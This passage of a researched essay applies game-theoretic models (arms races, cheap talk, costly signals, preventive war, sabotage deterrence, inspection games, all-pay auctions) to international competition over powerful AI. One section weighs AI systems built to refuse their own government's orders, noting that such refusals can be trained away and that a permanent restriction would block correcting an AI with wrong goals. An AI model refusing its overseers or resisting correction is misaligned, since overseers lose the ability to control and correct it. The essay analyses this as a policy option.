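The difference comes from the most reluctant governments. When the loss is 0.9, those with costs above 0.9 would rather be the only one unarmed than arm, which keeps the fear from spreading to everyone. Baliga and Sjöström rule out such governments by assuming that the loss, *d*, exceeds every possible cost. They then prove that an arms race is certain, for any gain above zero, if *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of types with a cost no higher than *c*. This multiplier condition, as they call it, holds if, at every cost level,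 there are enough types with lower costs to frighten the types at that level into arming. A later model by Baliga and Sjöström includes the most reluctant governments and adds an extremist who tries to manipulate both sides.

The condition fails if low-cost types are scarce. Suppose that the share of types below *c* is *c*² instead of *c*, the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 1. Then only 1 per cent of types are natural builders, and in one equilibrium 1.2 per cent build. Universal building remains an equilibrium too.

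The result that an arms race is certain also requires each government to be very unsure of the other's cost. If each is almost sure that the other's cost is close to some middling figure, a small chance that the other is an aggressive type doesn't set off the chain. The model therefore fits rivals who know little about each other better than rivals with decades of close contact. Baliga and Sjöström also assume that costs are independent, so a government can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own.

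Openness by one side about its cost can be enough to break the chain of mutual doubt. Suppose the gain is 0.1, the loss is 1, and one government's cost is revealed to be above 0.19. Then there is an equilibrium in which that government holds back, and so does its rival unless the rival is a natural builder. Four out of five governments could make restraint possible by disclosing their cost. Disclosing capabilities, by contrast, could push evenly matched rivals into cutting corners.

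In an AI race, *d* is what a state would lose if only its rival had the most powerful systems. Leaders who believe the loser will be at the winner's mercy consider *d* very high, and even a small doubt about the rival's intentions is most damaging then.

### When talk is enough

A treaty that nobody can enforce is cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. Every government in this game wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so each has a reason to sound peaceful. If the tougher governments simply announced that they were tough, they would give their rivals a reason to arm, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that this arrangement always leads to an arms race.

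They find another that works, in which governments with middling costs are the ones that sound aggressive:

- **Very tough** governments, with the lowest costs, say "dove" and build anyway.
- **Fairly tough** governments, with slightly higher costs, say "hawk".
- **Normal** governments, with the highest costs, say "dove" and hold back if they hear "dove" in reply.

If one side says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "hawk", neither builds, because each knows that the other is willing to match restraint. A fairly tough government says "hawk" because it worries mostly about guessing wrong, and that message removes the guesswork. A very tough one says "dove" because that gives it the best chance of facing a disarmed rival. The arrangement works because it separates the fairly tough governments, who had spread fear of the very tough to everyone else, from those who say "dove".

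For example, suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss is 1.5 and the gain is 0.01. Without talk, everybody builds. With talk, under the paper's conditions, 10 per cent of types are very tough, 8 per cent are fairly tough and 82 per cent are normal. About two-thirds of the time, neither side builds. In the remaining cases, one side builds alone about as often as both build.

Talk can do this only if the gain from building alone is small enough to make very tough governments rare. If the gain in this example is 0.1 instead of 0.01, no division into three groups satisfies the conditions. As the gain approaches zero, so does the chance of an arms race. But the governments may instead ignore each other's messages, or settle into a worse equilibrium in which they avoid a race only about half the time. Talk achieves nothing if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where building is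 always better.

Baliga and Sjöström find examples of each role in history. Before the First World War, Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to a German government that responded as a hawk, and the arms race continued. In 1935 Hitler played the false dove, signing an accord that limited his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. The 1963 test ban treaty may have been an agreement between two sincere doves. These cases illustrate the roles but are weak evidence for the theory, because historians can label a dove sincere or false only after seeing what it did.

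### Spirals of suspicion and how to rebuild trust

Governments usually watch each other for years, and a build-up in one year affects what rivals believe in the next. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that this can produce spirals of hostility even without the psychological bias that some scholars had blamed for them. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), he models states that may be "greedy" or may only want security, and finds that escalation gives rational rivals good reason for fear.

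A state can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about a rival's intentions after seeing whether the rival builds weapons. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is greedy. Greedy states always build, and security seekers build half the time because they are nervous. A build-up then raises the chance that the rival is greedy to 46 per cent, while restraint lowers it to zero. After a build-up, the chance would stay at 30 per cent if security seekers always built and rise to 100 per cent if they never did. A new weapons programme is therefore most alarming when a peaceful government in the same position would not have needed to start it.

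Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that two sides can eventually cooperate if both know when one has misread the other, but that private misreadings can trap them in conflict. A state that does not know its rival has misread it takes the rival's hostility as evidence that the rival is aggressive.

Kydd also studied how states can escape from mistrust. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Beginning with a smaller deal is one way to create this difference in willingness.

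As before, "cautious" countries have stag-hunt payoffs and "driven" countries have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In a single game, a cautious country races if the chance that its rival is also cautious is only one in five.

The contest can instead have two steps, with 40 per cent of the stakes in the first. Cautious countries show restraint in the first step, and continue to do so in the second only if the rival also showed restraint. A cautious country then expects a payoff of 1.48 from starting with restraint and 1.16 from starting with a race. A driven country expects 2.16 from racing at once and 1.68 from pretending to be cautious and cheating later. Each country's first move therefore reveals its type, and two cautious countries go on to cooperate.

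If the first step carries only 10 per cent of the stakes, a driven country does better by pretending to be cautious, because it gives up so little. If the step carries 70 per cent, a cautious country will not take the risk. An exchange of minor safety information between AI developers might risk too little to prove anything, whereas an immediate halt might require too much trust.

### Four kinds of costly signal

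A small first step is an example of a costly signal, an action whose drawbacks let others infer something about the sender or change what the sender will later want to do. Patell and Guest (2026) apply the idea in *Demonstrating Restraint* to the fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI and use it to threaten another country's survival. The other country might attack first to prevent that. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince it that an attack is unnecessary.

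In one model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal to its rival, which then decides whether to start a preventive conflict that would hurt both sides. If there is no conflict, the United States gains an advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Let a conflict cost each side 20, and let domination cost the rival 100. The rival attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent. An aggressive United States values domination at 50, and a restrained one gains nothing from it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek:

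| Kind of cost | Example | When the United States bears it | Can it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise | Only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |
| Sunk | Money spent at once | Whatever it does | No |
| Instalment | Upkeep paid in later years | Whatever it does later | No |
| Reducible | Assets handed to a third party | At the start, but it recovers them if it shows restraint | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |

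Sunk costs fail to distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one, because any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid a conflict. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the same conflict and then gain 50 from domination. Instalments have the same weakness.

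Tying hands and reducible costs work by changing what an aggressive government would later choose to do. Both kinds of government send the signal, so the rival can't tell which one it faces, but the rival is safe either way. This result depends on the rival treating the absence of a signal as a sign of aggression. An aggressive government will reveal itself only if it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it cannot use. For that to happen in this example, the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 70, and the government must fear an unused advantage at least as much as it fears a conflict.

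Patell and Guest have little faith in private diplomatic assurances, which are cheap talk. Cheap talk can work in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race game because some governments want to match their rival and therefore have a reason to be truthful. In Patell and Guest's game, both kinds of American government want to be left alone until they have their advantage. Diplomacy can still help by opening channels for the two sides to arrange stronger signals.

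### Why AI makes signals weaker

A country has reason to keep a promise only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain, and powerful AI could raise that gain enormously. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the value of domination in the example rises from 50 to 500, a penalty of 60 no longer deters. The penalty may also shrink. Governments normally keep their word partly because they will need each other again, but a country with overwhelming power might not need anyone. Its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited.

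A reducible cost avoids some of these problems by putting real assets at stake. The United States could, for instance, house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that it would lose them if it attacked. Patell and Guest see three difficulties. If the United States will eventually get its assets back, it can wait until then to attack. The amount at stake has to be large enough to matter to a country that AI has made far richer, yet small enough for politicians to accept. And an aggressive country with powerful AI might take the assets back by force. Keeping the chips abroad indefinitely solves the first difficulty, and the host's ability to destroy them at the first sign of an attack reduces the third.

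Intentions can also change, because elections bring in new leaders and leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. In the example, if a restrained government has more than a 20 per cent chance of turning aggressive and exploiting its advantage, the rival attacks even though it believes the government is restrained today.

Patell and Guest apply this argument to the equilibrium in which a promise binds both kinds of government, but there it needs an extra assumption. A penalty above 50 stops an aggressive government, including one that turned aggressive after making the promise, so a change of leadership is then dangerous only if the new leaders value domination more than the penalty. The argument is stronger against signals that show only what the present leaders want, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

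Ordinary uncertainty makes the task easier. The rival may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will get there, or that it would use the advantage for domination. If the rival puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each given the one before, the overall chance of domination is 10 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which it would attack. A modest signal could then be enough to stop a rival slightly above the threshold from attacking. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty is closer to the real situation than certainty of the worst.

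A signal can also reveal too much. Announcing special rules for AI weapons might lead a rival to conclude that such weapons are near, much as a safety warning can reveal that a lab is ahead. Rivals also may not distinguish between the American government and American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

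### Removing the option to exploit an advantage

A country would reassure its rivals most strongly by making it impossible for itself to dominate them, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when its own government asks. In a milder version, developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer describes how its AI should behave.

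Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can easily train them away. The rival would also have to confirm that the systems it knows about are safe and that there are no secret ones, which could require intrusive and costly inspection. Even an AI that looks harmless could help invent weapons that work without it, or help build a successor without the restriction. A restriction that survived every later generation might solve the successor problem, but it would prevent people from correcting an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

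Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon has to recognise an attack correctly, even though its owner has a reason to fake one and an enemy has a reason to hide one. Making a weapon shut down outside a permitted area is easier, since it only has to detect its own location. Alternatively, a country's key assets could lock or destroy themselves if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which a party's formal report of a serious violation would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. These ideas are all speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the most drastic ones today.

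### Why a worried state might attack first

War is wasteful, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how they can fail to reach one even if both are rational. One reason is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is that a government may be unable to commit to a bargain.

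Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. The winner of a war takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. One state makes an offer to a rival that may be weak, with a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning. A weak rival expects 40 from war and a strong one expects 60. An offer of 60 would satisfy either type and leave the first state with 40. But if there is only a 30 per cent chance that the rival is strong, the first state does better to offer 40. It then keeps 60 if the rival is weak and expects 20 from fighting a strong one, for an average of 48. This offer creates a 30 per cent chance of a war that neither side wanted. A strong rival cannot prevent the war just by saying that it is strong, because a weak one would say the same.

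Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that a large shift in power can cause war even when nothing is hidden. Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both know that one will soon have AI that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. It could then expect 80 from war, so it would leave its rival no more than 20. It might promise 45 today to avoid an attack, but it would have no reason to keep that promise later, so its rival does better to fight now. A smaller shift need not cause war. If the rising state's chance of winning grows by no more than 20 percentage points, which matches the war's combined cost of 20, it would still honour a division that gives its rival at least 40.

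If the problem is hidden information, better evidence of intentions can prevent the war. If the problem is commitment, the rising state has to change its own future incentives, which is why tying its hands works better than spending money in Patell and Guest's game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise consider preventive war most plausible when a country will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

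A state deciding whether to attack seldom knows how far its rival has got. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that watches a rival's weapons programme over time but sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. A simpler example shows how noisy evidence can lead a state to attack when it otherwise would not. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival's AI project is close to giving it the power to dominate. The state loses 20 if it attacks, which always works, and 100 if the rival dominates it. With no further evidence, the state leaves the project alone. Now suppose its intelligence service raises the alarm for 80 per cent of projects that are close and 20 per cent of those that are not. After an alarm, the chance that the project is close rises to 31 per cent, and the state attacks. Overall, it attacks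 26 per cent of the time, and in more than two-thirds of those cases the project was not close. If false alarms fall to 5 per cent, the state attacks about half as often.

The noisy intelligence leaves the watching state better off on average because it helps it stop most of the dangerous projects, but attacks rise from zero to a quarter of cases. A state that could wait for a second report would make fewer mistakes, though a fast-moving AI project might not leave enough time.

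The threat of retaliation has discouraged nuclear first strikes, but it may do less in an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from nuclear war and *I* is the upfront cost. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 5, the prize must be worth 1,010 when π is one half and 9,050 when it is one tenth. More destructive weapons make waiting more attractive, because a state that waits survives. In the paper's AGI race, waiting brings no such safety. If the leader controls its AGI, it dominates the other state completely, and if it loses control, both are ruined.

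That conclusion depends on domination being complete. Patell and Guest point out that a winner would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to an acceptable level, which would be technically very demanding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likens people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But preventive war depends more on what leaders believe than on what is possible. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that great powers with such fears have sometimes started preventive wars. Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND are among those who consider an AI-driven war unlikely, and Patell and Guest place them at the sceptical end of the debate.

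Rivals can also reach stability by building up arms. Fearon (2011) models states that accumulate weapons and can attack at any time. Two equal states either arm until neither could gain enough from a sudden build-up to make an attack worthwhile, or fight at the outset because reaching that point would cost too much. The peaceful outcome is more likely when technology favours defence. AI would fit this pattern poorly if a small lead grew rapidly into a large one, because a sudden build-up would then be worthwhile however much both sides had already built.

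### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the temptation to attack as a source of restraint. It calls the idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop the project from working at all, so deterrence does not depend on the loser being able to hit back.

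The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state. Suppose a successful bid is worth 50 to the state, a sabotaged bid is worth −20, and holding back is worth 0. The state will hold back only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 71 per cent. Rivals that detect 80 per cent of projects in time, and stop 80 per cent of those they detect, succeed only 64 per cent of the time, so the bid is still worthwhile. The threat is weaker still if nervous rivals also sabotage harmless projects. If they sabotage 30 per cent of them, holding back is worth −6 on average, and the required chance of success rises to 80 per cent.

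Critics have focused on these requirements. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, adds that recognisable warning signs must appear while intervening would still prevent smarter-than-human AI. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025).

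In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), also from MIRI, think that rivals can probably see and disrupt each other's projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They add that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and interfere with it. They expect threatened sabotage to lead to slower AI development and a lower risk of misuse than today's light regulation, but a higher risk of war.

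In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the danger of conflict comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. If states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, agreed limits and better communication could make the situation safer. This argument supports managing that temptation, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone.

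They also maintain that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that a state might be able to earn that trust. With the numbers above, a rival in their game attacks if it sees a 30 per cent chance of domination but not if it sees a 15 per cent chance, so a signal would only need to halve the rival's estimate to prevent an attack.

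## Models in which rivals randomise

Promises of restraint and threats of sabotage both depend on checking what a rival is doing. Checks cost money, so inspectors don't make them all the time, and a rival that could predict them would cheat in between. Inspectors therefore have a reason to be unpredictable, as do firms competing for a single prize and governments that want to use a secret without giving it away. In the models below, each of these players uses a mixed strategy.

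### How a mixed equilibrium works

In the earlier game of chicken, a lab gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither lab races, 1 if it alone holds back and 0 if both race. Suppose its rival races with probability *q*. Racing then brings the lab 4(1 − *q*) on average, and holding back brings 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. These are equal when *q* is one half, so the lab is then willing to do either. If the rival raced more often, the lab would always hold back, and if the rival raced less often, the lab would always race. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so there is an equilibrium in which each races half the time and expects a payoff of 2.

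Each lab's probability of racing therefore depends on the other lab's payoffs. If lab B comes to value racing alone at 5 while lab A's payoffs stay the same, B still races half the time, because that keeps A indifferent, but A now races two-thirds of the time. Because A races more often, B's expected payoff falls from 2 to about 1.7, even though B values racing alone more than before.

A greater shared danger can leave both labs better off. If each lab's payoff when both race drops from 0 to −3, each lab races only one time in five. The chance that both race falls from 25 to 4 per cent, and each lab's expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.6.

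These results assume that the labs play the mixed equilibrium. Chicken has two others, in which one lab always races and the other always gives way. The mixed equilibrium makes most sense when the labs cannot settle who should give way.

### The inspection game

Some games have only mixed equilibria. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether somebody is keeping a legal obligation they may want to break. Suppose a country has agreed to limit the size of its AI training runs. In each period it either complies or secretly exceeds the limit, while an inspector decides whether to visit its data centres.

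The country gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 16 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 by making a visit, which always exposes cheating, and loses 50 if it misses a violation. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Country complies | Country cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −1, 0 | −1, −16 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −50, 4 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the country always complied, the inspector would stop visiting to save the expense. The country would then cheat, the inspector would start visiting again, and the country would go back to complying.

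Let the inspector visit with probability *p* and the country cheat with probability *q*. The country is indifferent if cheating is worth nothing on average:

4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 0, so *p* = 4/20 = 20 per cent.

The inspector is indifferent if a visit costs as much as the violations it would otherwise expect to miss:

1 = 50*q*, so *q* = 1/50 = 2 per cent.

The inspector misses a violation in 1.6 per cent of periods. Its average loss, counting both visits and missed violations, is 1 per period, the same as if it visited every time.

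Changing one number at a time gives some surprising results:

| Change | Inspection | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% |
| Penalty rises from 16 to 36 | 10% | 2% |
| Gain from cheating rises from 4 to 8 | 33% | 2% |
| Cost of a visit falls from 1 to 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| Loss from a missed violation rises from 50 to 100 | 20% | 1% |
| Catching a violation costs the inspector an extra 25 | 20% | 4% |

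A heavier penalty reduces inspection but does not change how often cheating occurs. The cheating rate has to keep the inspector indifferent between visiting and not visiting, and the penalty does not affect the inspector's payoffs. If a heavier penalty made cheating rarer, the inspector would stop visiting, and cheating would become worthwhile again. Missed violations rise slightly, from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent of periods, because there are fewer visits.

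Cheaper inspections reduce cheating, so the cost of monitoring matters to any agreement on AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) draws on research into inspection games to study how growing computing power affects the verification of AI restraint.

The last row of the table reflects a common assumption in this research. As von Stengel (2014) notes in *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector usually prefers compliance to catching a violation, because a violation means that the inspection regime has failed. An inspector that would be embarrassed to find a violation has less reason to look for one, so the country cheats more.

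Penalties matter more if the inspector cannot afford to visit as often as it would like. Suppose it can visit in only 10 per cent of periods. With a penalty of 16, the country expects to gain 2 from cheating, so it always cheats. Raising the penalty to 40 brings cheating back down to 2 per cent.

### Announcing the odds in advance

The inspector does much better if it can commit to a visiting rate before the country chooses. Suppose it announces that it will visit in 21 per cent of periods, picked at random. The country's expected payoff from cheating is then 0.79 × 4 − 0.21 × 16 = −0.2, so it always complies. The inspector's average loss is 0.21 per period, compared with 1 without the announcement.

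Michael Maschler, an Israeli game theorist, found this effect in 1966. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls it leadership, because the inspector moves first by announcing its strategy and committing to it. The inspector checks at almost the same rate as before, but the country stops cheating altogether. A heavier penalty now also helps the inspector. If the country loses 36 when caught, an inspection rate just above 10 per cent is enough to deter it, which halves the inspector's spending.

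Inspectors never find anything in a country that always complies, so they are tempted to skip visits. If the country suspects that they will, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Von Stengel therefore imagines a "roulette wheel" that picks the visits with verifiable odds. Under an AI treaty, a public draw with published odds, held at the last moment, could decide which data centres to visit and when. Everyone could then see whether the inspectors turned up.

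Real inspections miss some cheating. If a visit exposes it only 80 per cent of the time, the visiting rate needed to deter it rises from 20 to 25 per cent. If a visit exposes it 20 per cent of the time, the inspector has to visit in every period, and if detection is any less likely, even that is not enough. At 20 per cent detection, raising the penalty from 16 to 36 would cut the required visiting rate from 100 to 50 per cent. Detection could easily be this poor for AI if a country can hide a data centre or find a way to train the same model with less computing power.

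Inspectors also raise false alarms. If visits expose 80 per cent of cheating but 5 per cent of visits to compliant countries lead to punishment, the required inspection rate is about 26 per cent. The inspector then punishes a compliant country in 1.3 per cent of periods. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedures in advance leads to compliance even when inspections can raise false alarms.

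### A few inspections over many periods

Arms control treaties often allow only a set number of inspections. Melvin Dresher, who had helped to devise the prisoner's dilemma, analysed this problem for RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). He considers an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items from an assembly line, or of tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The inspected country can count the inspections, so it knows when none are left.

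Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in three quarters, with the same payoffs as before, and the country can cheat at most once. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should use the visit with probability 1/7 in each of the first two quarters and 5/7 in the third. The inspector tends to wait because the country can cheat safely after the visit.

With these odds the country expects to gain 8/7, or about 1.1, whichever quarter it picks. If it cheats at once, the inspector catches it one time in seven, so its expected gain is (6 × 4 − 16)/7 = 8/7. If it waits for the third quarter, it cheats only if the inspector has already used the visit, which happens two times in seven, so its expected gain is 2/7 × 4 = 8/7.

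If the inspector commits to these odds, the country complies while the visit is still available and cheats once the inspector has used it. The country therefore cheats 29 per cent of the time, and the inspector never catches it.

Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix the average number of inspections and leave their timing to a public random device. In this example, an inspection chance of just over 20 per cent in each quarter would deter cheating throughout. The inspector would make about 0.6 visits on average, compared with up to one under the quota. But about 10 per cent of the time the inspector would need two or three visits, so the country would have to accept inspections without a fixed limit.

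Von Stengel also lets the country cheat several times and gain a different amount each time. A thief who steals nuclear material in stages, for example, gains most from the theft that completes a bomb. The inspector does not know how many thefts it has missed. Von Stengel proves that the best inspection odds depend on that number unless the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the country would have gained from it.

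### Spending races as all-pay auctions

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. Economists use it to model research races, lobbying and election campaigns, in which losers cannot recover what they have spent. The model suits an AI race in which one developer takes the whole market and the others have still paid for their data centres.

Suppose two firms both value winning at 100 and each secretly decides how much to spend. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium. If one firm were certain to spend 60, the other would spend slightly more, the first would then want to outspend the second, and so on up to 100. At that point the loser would do better to spend nothing, and the winner could then cut its own spending almost to zero.

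*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out the mixed equilibria. When two equal firms compete for a prize worth 100, each spends an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends *x* wins with probability *x*/100, so its expected winnings equal its spending and its expected profit is zero. Each firm spends 50 on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize on average. Their combined spending exceeds the prize half the time.

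A contest among three or more equal firms has many equilibria, but average total spending is still 100 in all of them. If three firms all follow the same strategy, each spends about 33 on average. In another equilibrium, one of the three stays out half the time.

Firms spend much less in an uneven race than in an even one. If the weaker firm values the prize at only 50, it never spends more than that, so the stronger firm has no reason to spend more either.

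| | Equal firms | Stronger firm | Weaker firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 100 each | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of spending nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average spending | 50 each | 25 | 12.5 |
| Chance of winning | 50% each | 75% | 25% |
| Expected profit | 0 each | 50 | 0 |

Total spending falls from 100 to 37.5. Baye and colleagues point out that differences in value can also represent differences in ability, because a weaker competitor needs more effort to get the same result. Close rivals therefore waste the most money, just as they took the greatest risks in several models of hidden capability. Adding a second weak firm can slightly reduce total spending. If two firms that each value the prize at 50 compete with the stronger one in the same way, the total falls to about 36.

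The firms randomise because the smallest lead in spending guarantees victory. If each firm's chance of winning instead equals its share of total spending, two equal firms competing for a prize of 100 each spend exactly 25, without randomising, and each expects a profit of 25. Luck removes the need to be unpredictable and halves expected total spending from 100 to 50. If AI progress depends on uncertain research as well as money, the result that rivals spend the whole prize probably overstates the cost of racing.

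In the war of attrition, a close relative of the all-pay auction, the winner pays only as much as the loser did, and rivals may choose at random when to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) cites research on both games.

### An all-pay contest for AGI

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri applied an all-pay contest to the race for AGI in 2020. Their version includes luck, and both teams can fail. If team 1 invests *x*₁ and team 2 invests *x*₂, team 1 wins with probability

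*a*₁*x*₁/(*b*₁ + *x*₁ + *x*₂),

where *a*₁ is the best chance that its technology allows and *b*₁ measures how hard the research is for it. Each unit of investment costs *c*₁, and the prize is worth 1. The teams try to maximise their chance of winning, subject to not expecting a loss.

Under this condition, team 1 can afford to keep investing only until total investment, *x*₁ + *x*₂, reaches *a*₁/*c*₁ − *b*₁, which Naudé and Dimitri call its competition coefficient. Suppose *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.1 for both teams, while *a* is 0.8 for team 1 and 0.6 for team 2. Their coefficients are then 6 and 4. Team 1 invests 6, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of success, and team 2 stays out because any investment would lose money on average. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, so a race for AGI is unlikely to have many entrants.

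That conclusion depends on what the teams want. If team 1 maximises profit instead, it invests only 1.5, and team 2 enters with 2.5. Team 2 then has a 25 per cent chance of winning and team 1 only 20 per cent, although team 1 has the better technology.

Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing the winner more heavily if its AGI is less friendly, meaning that it serves human interests less well. In the example, a tax of 75 per cent on both teams would stop all investment. They also suggest that governments offer second prizes for useful systems that fall short of AGI, partly through public procurement. But second prizes increase investment, which raises the chance that somebody builds AGI. Naudé and Dimitri say this makes public control more urgent.

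The teams in this model choose how much to invest but not how careful to be, so the argument that fewer teams would make AGI safer comes from Armstrong and colleagues, not from the model. A tax on unfriendly AGI would work only if a government could measure friendliness and still collect the tax after something had gone badly wrong. No team in the model randomises, because luck decides the winner and the teams know each other's technology and costs.

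### Randomness that comes from private information

Mixed strategies face two well-known objections. People and firms seldom seem to make important decisions at random, and a player that is indifferent between two actions has no particular reason to choose them with the exact probabilities that keep its opponent indifferent. The Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi answered both objections in 1973 with an argument now called purification.

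Harsanyi assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only that player can see. In the inspection game, suppose a visit lowers the inspectors' payoff by between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on how busy they are. The country gains between 3.9 and 4.1 from undetected cheating, depending on how its research is going. All values within each range are equally likely. Each side knows its own figure but only the range of the other's.

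In equilibrium, the inspector visits whenever a visit costs less than about 0.94, and the country cheats whenever the gain is above about 4.096. Neither side randomises, and almost every type strictly prefers its action. Yet the inspector visits about 20.4 per cent of the time and the country cheats about 1.9 per cent of the time, very close to the original 20 and 2 per cent. The match gets closer as the two ranges narrow. Harsanyi showed that almost any mixed equilibrium can arise in this way from small, independent variations in payoffs.

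The same thing happens in a spending race. Suppose two firms each value the prize at somewhere between 0 and 100, every value is equally likely, and each firm knows only its own. A firm that values the prize at *v* then spends *v*²/200, which is 12.5 if the prize is worth 50 to it and 50 if the prize is worth 100. Each firm's valuation determines its spending, but its rival cannot predict that spending because it doesn't know the valuation. Together the firms spend about 33 on average.

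Now suppose instead that both values lie between 95 and 105. Small differences in value now lead to very different spending:

| Value of the prize to the firm | 95 | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount it spends** | 0 | 24 | 49 | 74 | 100 |

Spending is spread almost evenly between 0 and 100, as in the mixed equilibrium, and the firms together spend about 98 on average. If one lab spent heavily and a similar lab spent little, an outsider might conclude that they had very different views of AI, even though their views were almost the same.

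Purification requires each side's private circumstances to be independent of the other's. For AI labs, this assumption is as doubtful as it is in the models of hidden capability. If a breakthrough raised the value of the prize for two labs at once, both would spend more, and each could partly predict the other's spending.

### Research for the US disarmament agency

Randomising can also protect a secret. The theory of this began with research for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. The agency wanted to understand gradual disarmament, in which neither side could be sure what an agreement was worth because it did not know the other's arsenal or capacity to make weapons.

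The work ran from 1965 to 1968 through Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton. According to Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn helped bring together a group that included Robert Aumann, Gerard Debreu, Harsanyi, Maschler and Reinhard Selten. Aumann, Debreu, Harsanyi and Selten later won the Nobel prize in economics. Other researchers often cited the group's reports, but for decades they were hard to obtain. In 1995, Aumann and Maschler published five chapters from them in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Richard Stearns wrote one of the five and co-wrote another.

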